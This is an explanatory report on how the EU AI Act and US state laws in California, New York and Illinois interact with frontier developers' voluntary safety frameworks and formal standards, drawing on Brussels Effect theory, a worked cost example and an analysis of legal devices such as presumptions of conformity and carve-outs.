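# How Regional Laws Change the Voluntary Safety Standards of AI Developers

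## What are voluntary AI safety standards, and which laws now bear on them?

Voluntary AI safety standards are rules that nobody is legally required to follow when building, testing or releasing AI systems. Companies write some of them for themselves, and non-governmental standards bodies write others for whole industries. Such rules are called private standards, a category that is much older than AI and includes privately written accounting rules for company reports and rules for registering internet domain names. A private standard can gain legal force when a contract or statute requires compliance.

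Laws that impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models are recent. The European Union's AI Act began to do so in August 2025, California followed in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. By August 2025, some leading developers had been publishing their own safety rules for almost two years, and international committees had issued their first AI standards. This report is about what happens to such voluntary standards when a law covers the same subject.

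### The developer's own safety framework

A voluntary safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. In the founding description, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or improving its models until those protections improve.

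METR's example of biological weapons shows how such a policy works. The developer tests whether a model could guide someone without much training through making a weapon. If it could, the developer must prevent users from getting that help, through monitoring, access restrictions or trained refusals, and must keep anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained system). The developer does not deploy the model, even inside the company, if it cannot prevent this misuse. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no further models with that ability until its security improves. METR also wanted each policy to explain how outsiders could verify compliance and how the company would avoid rushed changes to the policy.

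Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), effective 19 September 2023, set out a series of "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for further assessment or safeguards, with measures for storing the model and for letting people use it. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that test for an early ability to replicate itself. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training any level 3 model. It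 also committed to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

Other developers followed with policies that are similar in structure but not uniform. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. The most common risk categories were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, internal or external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine named conditions for halting deployment, and eight named conditions for halting development. Decision-making is usually internal. OpenAI, for example, derives its thresholds from accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and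 approves those accounts.

Governments influenced these voluntary standards from early on. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that it had drawn on emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for company safety policies. Then, at the opening of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a common set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

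AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the Seoul text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to "contribute to and take into account" international standards.

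The commitments contain no penalty and name no body to check compliance. Sixteen companies signed originally, and four more joined later. Only ten of the original sixteen appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies, which came ten months after the deadline. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

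Several people close to these texts expected legislation to follow. In the UK government's press release for Seoul, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. METR had already written that it did not intend its scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, and it revised that wording in October 2023 after some readers worried that it meant the opposite.

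### The formal standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish formal standards, which are drafted in committees. Both are non-governmental bodies in Geneva whose members each represent a country. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other subjects. They share a committee on information technology, which has a subcommittee for AI. Members send experts, many of them company employees, who draft a standard over several years. The members then vote on it. Neither organisation can compel anyone to use the standard.

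ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI standard that companies cite most often. It is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems the audits find. An outside certification firm then checks that these procedures exist and that staff follow them. The certificate is evidence about the procedures, not about the safety of any particular model, and the standard does not require a developer to stop at any capability threshold.

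CEN and CENELEC, the European Committee for Standardization and its electrotechnical counterpart, do similar work in Brussels. Their members are the national standards bodies of the EU states and some neighbouring countries, and each must adopt a finished European standard as its national one and withdraw any that conflict with it. Unlike ISO and the IEC, they are also tied to legislation, because the European Commission can request a standard from them and give it legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards for the AI Act, mainly for its rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

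### The laws

The AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Companies may sign the EU Code, a code of practice published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

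For the first year the Commission could not penalise a breach of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Article 101 of the Act caps the fines for general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

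California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that roughly five to eight companies are in this group. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that covers ten listed topics. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. In the statute's opening findings, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

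New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter, but the state amended it to move closer to California's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. As in California, large developers must publish a framework. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

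Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same penalties as New York's law. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must file an ownership disclosure with the state from January 2027, and the framework and audits become mandatory a year later.

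The signing dates of the last two laws come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

| Law | Adopted or signed | First duties apply | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
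| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

These laws resemble, in form, the policies that companies had already written. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four measures in the state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also finds that the more demanding state bills failed, while those close to industry practice passed.

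The laws and the voluntary standards match less closely in substance. All three states define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, if it happens in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack by an AI without human supervision. Anthropic's 2023 policy described catastrophes on a larger scale, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The EU expects developers of the most capable models to address harmful manipulation, which only two of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, covered in their frameworks. A company's existing framework could therefore meet much of what these laws require, but probably not all of it.

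### What can happen to the private text

A developer with its own framework can respond to such a law by changing the framework's text. It might add a risk category that the law names or publish something it used to keep private. It might also make the framework less strict by deleting a promise, because breaking that promise, which carried no penalty in 2024, can now lead to a fine.

Alternatively, the developer can leave its existing framework unchanged and write a separate compliance framework to meet the legal duty. The company then has two sets of commitments, which may differ in scope and strictness. The statutory penalties apply to those in the compliance framework.

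The remaining possibility is that the company only relabels its existing policy. It declares that the policy is the document the law requires, perhaps adds a table matching the policy's paragraphs to the statute's, and keeps testing and safeguarding its models the same way. This can still matter a little, because under SB 53 the old promises become enforceable once the company publishes them as its legal framework.

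The same possibilities apply to formal standards. An ISO and IEC committee can revise an international standard to suit European law. CEN and CENELEC can also write a separate European standard, or adopt the international text unchanged under a European number.

It is hard to tell which of these has happened, because frameworks also change for reasons unrelated to law. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provided for updates, and their models have become far more capable since they wrote the first versions. Companies also read draft laws, so they can revise a framework before the law that prompted the revision is passed. A new version that appears shortly after a law takes effect is therefore weak evidence of the law's influence. A change that matches something specific to the law, such as a new section on harmful manipulation after the EU required one, is better evidence, as is a developer's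 own explanation of why it made the change. SB 53 should produce more of those explanations, because it requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

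## Why would a company apply one region's rules everywhere?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only in the EU market, so a developer could build one version for Europe and another, outside those rules, for Japan or Texas. A developer that follows the European rules everywhere must have a reason other than legal duty. The best-known explanation is that following one set of practices often costs less than following two.

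### From the California effect to the Brussels Effect

The political scientist David Vogel described an early case in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had led the other American states on car emission standards since the early 1970s, and other states later tightened their standards to match. Vogel's example, now known as the California effect, suggested that trade could lead to stricter rules. Critics of free trade had feared that governments would weaken their rules to compete for business.

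Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied the idea to the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that the EU could set rules for world markets without anyone else's agreement, and expanded the argument into a book in 2020. In the de facto Brussels Effect, a company that has adjusted to EU rules for its European sales applies them worldwide, although no other government requires it. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other legislatures adopt the EU's rules, often because companies that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

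Vogel described companies that had to meet a strict standard in one place and then lobbied for similar standards in others, which works only if another legislature acts. People often cite California's cars as an example of the de facto effect, but Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel never suggested carmakers changed the cars they sold in states without strict rules.

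Even for that process, the statistical evidence is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found signs of it among developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) studied US states' spending on reducing all kinds of pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence. The effect may be real for traded products such as cars but weak for environmental policy as a whole.

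### Bradford's five conditions and the frontier developer

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the original article, sets out five conditions:

1. The jurisdiction has a large market.
2. It has the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules.
3. It prefers strict rules.
4. The rules apply to inelastic targets, meaning things that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers.
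5. The company's product or conduct is non-divisible, meaning that law, technology or cost keeps it from using different standards in different markets.

The first four conditions explain why a company complies in Europe. Only the fifth explains why it would comply anywhere else.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022) applied a modified version of these conditions to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. The paper came out three months before ChatGPT, when the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. It forecast that companies would probably apply parts of the Act outside the EU, and that other legislatures would probably adopt parts of it.

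Siegmann and Anderljung were probably right about market size. They used three rough methods to estimate the EU's share of the world AI market, got figures between 15% and 22%, and settled on at least 15%. In Bradford's account, the effect depends on how much a company sells in the EU compared with elsewhere. An EU directive on recycling and toxic metals in cars hardly affected American carmakers, because they sold almost no cars there, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adapted. The leading American AI developers sell widely in Europe, so they are more like the Korean and Japanese carmakers. The frontier AI market also has a few large multinational companies. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect to be stronger in such a market, because each company can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales.

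Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The draft Act allowed large fines, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that regulators would have enough staff to impose them. The Commission expected each member state to hire between 1 and 25 extra people. Enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had also been slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's regulator remained unresolved. The final Act avoids part of this problem because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, but the Office's power to fine is only a few months old. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects any fine to follow a long exchange in which the company can respond and correct the problem. A company that expects weak enforcement might not fully comply with the EU's rules even in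 Europe, let alone apply them elsewhere.

The third condition requires the EU to be stricter than other jurisdictions on at least one point. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this to hold against the United States, and at the federal level it has, since Congress has passed no general AI law. They also thought that EU-style rules might spread to individual states, especially California. Three states now have such laws, so the EU is no longer the only strict regulator. Bradford had considered the case where different jurisdictions are strictest on different points. A company that cannot separate its markets may then end up following a combination of rules stricter than any single law. For example, a frontier developer might assess harmful manipulation because of EU law and hire an independent auditor because of Illinois law.

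The fourth condition mostly holds. Europeans will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, and a developer cannot avoid European rules by training its model elsewhere if it still supplies the model in Europe. But a company can choose when to enter the European market. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some companies would launch elsewhere first and pay for European compliance later.

### What a developer can and cannot divide

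Whether the fifth condition holds can vary within a company. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a product as "forking" when its European and non-European versions separate. If they separate early, for example because the law requires different training data, the company has to duplicate most of its work. If they separate late, differing only in a setting or an on-screen notice, the second version costs little.

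Training a separate model for one region is the clearest case of an early fork. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, when the computation used for leading models was doubling roughly every six months. Serving another customer is comparatively cheap once the model exists, so a developer that trained a separate model for Europe would give up much of what makes the business profitable.

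Security is also very hard to limit to one region. Someone who steals a model's weights from an American data centre has the same model that Europeans use, so a developer gains little by protecting only its European copies. Similarly, a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office learns the result for every country where it offers that model. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company might then feel compelled to fix any fault worldwide, particularly if an American court could later hold that it had known about the fault. They also suggest that a company might instead split its products, so that a fault found in Europe would not count as knowledge about the version sold elsewhere.

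Product features are much easier to vary by region. In response to revised European rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can tell only users with European internet addresses that they are talking to an AI. It can also filter a model's answers in one region, although a filter that blocks help with weapons is much less useful if users can get around it by appearing to be somewhere else. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), which forecast only a limited Brussels Effect, pointed out that companies already design many smartphone apps for particular countries.

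Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first report on a model for the EU's AI Office. The team can write the report for Europe alone or make it usable by regulators in other countries too. Christoph argues that one package will be enough if the EU adopts a common format that other countries recognise. If the AI Office instead accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and the team may have to prepare five packages.

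A safety framework describes practices that mostly can't be split by region. A developer can therefore test and secure its models the same way worldwide, but make legally binding promises about that work only where a law requires them.

### A worked example

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the company as choosing between leaving the EU, offering two versions, and complying everywhere. The following simplified example shows what the choice depends on, using invented numbers in millions of dollars a year.

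Suppose the EU requires extra testing and changes to training before a developer releases a model. Complying everywhere costs the company 60, including sales it loses outside Europe because its models arrive later. Complying only in Europe costs 45. The saving is small because most of the expense is testing staff and tools, which the company needs in either case. Complying only in Europe also means keeping two versions of the model, which costs another 70 because the rule affects training. The company's European profit before these costs is 400.

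Splitting would cost 115 (45 plus 70), while complying everywhere costs 60. The company therefore complies everywhere and keeps a European profit of 340 after compliance costs.

If the rule concerns only a feature that the company can switch off for European users, keeping two versions costs 5 instead of 70. The total cost of splitting is then 50, which is 10 less than complying everywhere, so the company splits.

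Finally, suppose the European profit at stake is 30 instead of 400. Both ways of complying cost more than that, so the company leaves, or waits until the costs fall or the market grows.

| Case | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of complying in Europe only, with two versions | European profit at stake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule affects training | 60 | 45 + 70 = 115 | 400 | Comply everywhere |
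| Rule affects a feature | 60 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 400 | Split |
| Same rule, small market | 60 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 30 | Leave or delay |

The size of the European profit does not affect the choice between the first two options. A large market keeps the company in Europe, but does not by itself make it apply the rule elsewhere.

If customers outside Europe see European compliance as a sign of quality and pay more for it, the extra revenue also offsets part of the cost of complying everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the EU's CE safety mark has this kind of reputation in Australia and New Zealand.

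Cost figures are scarce, but one study for the Commission, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. These sums are small for a frontier developer, and once it has such a system, it has little reason to run a second one. This is partly why Siegmann and Anderljung expected internal risk management to spread more readily than, for example, rules that require training on local data, which would force companies to make separate versions for different regions.

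### What companies have done

Several companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while Ireland's privacy regulator was asking for more information. Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. European iPhone users got them in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

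These cases show that companies can set different release dates for different regions without much trouble. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because all three happened before its duties for general-purpose models began, and the first two concerned other laws.

Supporters of the Brussels Effect cite privacy law most often as a precedent. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the law's de facto effect as robust and cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans the right to both delete and transfer their data.

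Frankenreiter tested the claim on a larger scale by tracking the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-level protection worldwide. Most of those that brought their policies into line with the GDPR took steps to limit at least some of the new protections to Europeans. He concludes that the cost of treating customers differently was probably not the main reason some companies extended the protections worldwide, and that others might do so to attract customers or improve their reputation. This finding is a serious problem for the cost explanation, since privacy was supposed to be one of its best cases. Privacy policies are also a close parallel for safety frameworks, because both are published documents that a company can easily write in two versions.

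The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, analysed the disclosures of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the EU AI Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's Euronews report on the findings, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The United States is home to 35% of these non-EU companies, more than any other country.

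The percentages describe a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which about 96, or roughly 3% of the whole sample, are outside the EU. The Foundation itself says the effect is not yet widespread and is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives.

A company that cites the Act knows about it and considers it worth mentioning to investors or customers, but may not have changed anything or applied European rules to its customers elsewhere. Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it binds any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be describing a law they have to obey in Europe, which is not evidence of a Brussels Effect. The sample also consists mostly of companies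 that use AI, so it provides little evidence about frontier developers. The report notes that, among frontier developers, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with elements of the EU Code to keep their access to the European market, whereas Meta refused to sign it.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (The Brussels Times, 2026), an opinion article on the same data, is more optimistic. It acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by making Europe-specific versions of their products, but suggests that separate AI governance systems for different markets may be too complex and risky. That is plausible for internal procedures, but Frankenreiter's results give less reason to expect companies to publish the same commitments in every market.

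### Few legislatures have copied the Act

The evidence for a de jure effect is weaker. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, compared the AI Act with legislation in other countries and found that few had imitated it. Peru has passed two AI laws that follow the European model, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Canada and Brazil drafted similar bills. Canada's lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in late 2024, after some of the stricter provisions were removed under industry pressure. The UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland chose lighter approaches.

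South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the European language of risk and transparency, but it does not require outside audits before a product goes on sale, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000. Bologa attributes the general pattern to the EU's AI Act, which is complicated, imposes large costs before a product reaches the market, and arrived before governments had agreed on a common approach.

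Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's close trading partners were especially likely to copy its rules, so the British and Swiss decisions count against their forecast. However, Bologa compares only national governments and leaves out the American states, whose laws for frontier developers resemble the EU Code in several respects. Most of what other countries declined to copy was the Act's system for high-risk uses.

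Ben Crum, a political scientist in Amsterdam, thinks the Brussels Effect is the wrong model for AI. He prefers Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries its own rules, watches the results elsewhere and borrows what seems to work. Their rules may converge over time, but no single government sets the standard.

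Crum gives two main reasons. The first is that AI applications are easy to adapt to different markets. They lack the network effects of a social media platform, and customers can often replace one model with another, so he expects a more fragmented industry. The second is that the Act contains few concrete rules for others to copy. Apart from its list of banned uses and some transparency duties, it mostly sets out procedures. It leaves standards bodies, companies and the AI Office to work out what counts as adequate testing or risk management.

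His first reason is much stronger for applications than for the models underneath them. The second also applies to frontier developers. A company that wants to follow the Act worldwide must first know what it requires, and much of that depends on texts that the companies help write. Crum expects those texts to draw on experience outside Europe, so other regions would influence the EU's rules as well as be influenced by them.

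## By what legal devices does a law change the text of a private standard?

Legislatures rarely edit private standards themselves. They attach legal consequences to following, publishing or ignoring a standard, and its author then decides whether to rewrite it. Five legal devices work this way, and different ones put pressure on a standard's scope, its definitions, the evidence it requires, or the way its author makes decisions.

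### Following the text counts as proof

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. To check whether it has done enough, a developer can consult a harmonised standard or a code of practice, which have different legal weight.

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The two articles use almost the same words in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act showing the July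 2026 amendments.

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer tested its model too little for cyberattack abilities. If the developer followed a harmonised standard on testing, the law presumes that it met its duty, and the Office would have to show otherwise. If it followed the EU Code, it can present that as evidence, but the Office can find the evidence insufficient without having to overcome a presumption.

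The Code does not grant a presumption of conformity, though descriptions of it often get this wrong. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models reserve the presumption for harmonised standards and call a code a temporary tool until those exist. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, has since confirmed that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

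Signing the Code still has advantages. Under its guidelines, the European Commission focuses enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, and it may treat their commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses these benefits for that chapter's duties. Companies that don't sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta, which did not sign, may therefore have to compare its practices with the Code anyway. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

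CEN and CENELEC committees draft the harmonised standards. The EU Code was instead written by thirteen independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry's role in writing standards, together with the discretion developers keep under the Act, could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

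This device brings a standards body more users, because following its text becomes the easiest way to comply. The body also gives up some independence, since the Commission can decline to cite a standard that does not meet its request. The EU's highest court has also held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, which weakens the bodies' control over who can read them for free.

The text is likely to cover more subjects. A harmonised standard creates a presumption only for the duties it covers, so its drafters have a reason to add a clause for every duty. Article 56 similarly lists subjects that a code should cover, including the types and sources of systemic risk. The evidence should also become more specific. *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief by Prović, who works at the AI Office, and Lisa Soder, finds that the framework the Code requires mirrors the policies developers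 already had but adds details such as risk thresholds set in advance. The amount of risk a company accepts may change less, because developers still choose that level themselves, as CSET points out.

A regulator can also change what a code means without changing its words. In July 2026 the AI Office told the signatories at a meeting how it interprets several of the Code's measures, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The Office accepts marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under these clauses, a company judges a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. A company with a broad clause of this kind in its framework now has a reason to narrow it, although nobody has amended the Code.

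### A legislature adopts the text but refuses parts of it

A company can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance another way. It loses that choice when a legislature makes a private standard binding.

The legislature then has to decide what happens when the private body revises its standard. A law that refers to one dated edition soon falls behind, but one that refers to whatever edition is current lets a private committee change the law without a vote in the legislature. For company accounts, the EU chose to approve international standards one at a time and kept the right to refuse particular passages, a refusal known as a carve-out.

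The private body gains users who cannot stop using its standard, but it risks having a second official version, a serious problem if the standard's main attraction is that everyone uses the same one. The body still drafts the text. A legislature that can only accept or delete passages has the most influence before the text is final, so it will probably press for earlier consultation or for a say in who oversees the body. The body's governance may therefore change along with the disputed rules and definitions.

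The AI Act used to contain a similar device. Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, although it was unclear whether approval would have bound companies that had not signed. The Digital Omnibus deleted this power in July 2026. According to its preamble, formal approval was not strictly necessary because the codes have so little legal effect.

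A form of carve-out remains possible for harmonised standards, because the Commission can publish a standard "with a restriction" (Article 43 of the Act). A company that makes a high-risk biometric system can normally assess the system itself if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards, but it must bring in an outside assessor for any restricted part of a standard. The Commission can therefore make a passage less useful without rewriting it, which gives the committee that wrote the passage a reason to revise it.

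### An authority recognises private schemes

A public authority can also set criteria and accept certificates from any private scheme that meets them. The EU does this for biofuels, where a certificate from a recognised scheme helps a supplier show that its fuel is sustainable enough to count towards legal targets.

The owner of the certification scheme drafts the changes, and the authority checks the result against the criteria for recognition. Recognition brings customers who need the certificate for legal reasons and might not otherwise have bought one. But the authority can withdraw recognition, and it can also recognize other schemes.

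The scheme's scope should expand to include any legal criterion it lacked, and its auditing rules should become stricter, because the authority relies on certificates it did not issue. Requirements above the legal minimum are more vulnerable, because a demanding scheme may lose customers to a cheaper certificate with the same legal value unless it relaxes those requirements or sells them as an optional extra. How much this happens depends on whether buyers care about anything beyond the legal minimum.

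The AI Act does not recognise private certification schemes for frontier models. Its nearest equivalent is Article 42, under which a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but those schemes are public. Illinois may create more demand for private schemes, because its auditors will need an agreed way to judge whether a developer has followed its own framework.

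### The law forbids what the private rule requires

A law can change a private rule without mentioning it. The private rules for internet domain names required companies, by contract, to publish the contact details of the people who registered the names. In 2018 this requirement came into conflict with the GDPR, and the companies had to break either their contracts or the law.

When a law conflicts with a private standard, the body that wrote the standard gains nothing directly. If it does nothing, its members will stop complying with the rule, and its other rules may lose authority. It usually has to draft a replacement quickly and with limited help, because a regulator can tell it which practice is illegal without telling it what to do instead. Most of the change should be in the conflicting clause. The change may apply worldwide if companies cannot easily tell which customers the law protects.

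The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. To check that its safeguards work, a developer may have to try to make a model produce such material, a practice called red-teaming. A broad ban could have made it illegal for a developer to carry out a testing commitment in its own framework. The European Parliament and Council dealt with this by exempting cases in which national law provides a defence, and the preamble gives legitimate red-teaming as an example. Because the exemption depends on national law, a developer might still need to check where its testers can legally do this work.

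### A company must publish its own rules and follow them

California's SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. The law penalises false statements as well as broken commitments.

The company drafts the text alone and can choose how strict to make it. A broken promise can now lead to a fine, so lawyers who had little reason to object to "we will pause training" in a voluntary policy may prefer "we will consider whether to pause training".

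The list of required topics should make frameworks broader, while the penalties should make companies more cautious about what they promise in them. The penalties may also lead a company to define a dangerous capability narrowly, so that its promises apply to fewer models. A reader who looks only at the promises will miss this change. The company may also add a procedure for approving exceptions, so that an unusual decision still counts as following the framework.

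A company might keep strong promises anyway, because customers and employees value them or because deleting one would attract criticism. These reasons depend on people outside the company being able to read the text, as they can in California. Under the EU Code, developers give the AI Office more detailed documents, but CSET notes that they have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. Public criticism is therefore less likely to protect a promise that a company makes only in its European documents.

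### The threat that the authority will write its own rules

Private standards bodies also have to consider that, if they produce nothing or something too weak, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", under Article 41 of the AI Act. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard listed in the Official Journal and none likely to be listed there within a reasonable period.

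Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. A company that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching specifications. The standards bodies can therefore regain their role by finishing their own standard.

Article 56(9) contains a similar threat for codes of practice. The Commission could impose common rules on developers of general-purpose models if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The experts had already missed the Act's target of 2 May. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they delivered the EU Code on 10 July, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that it was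 adequate. The experts finished about three weeks before the power became available, so the threat may have worked, but the developers' legal duties also began on 2 August, which was reason enough to finish.

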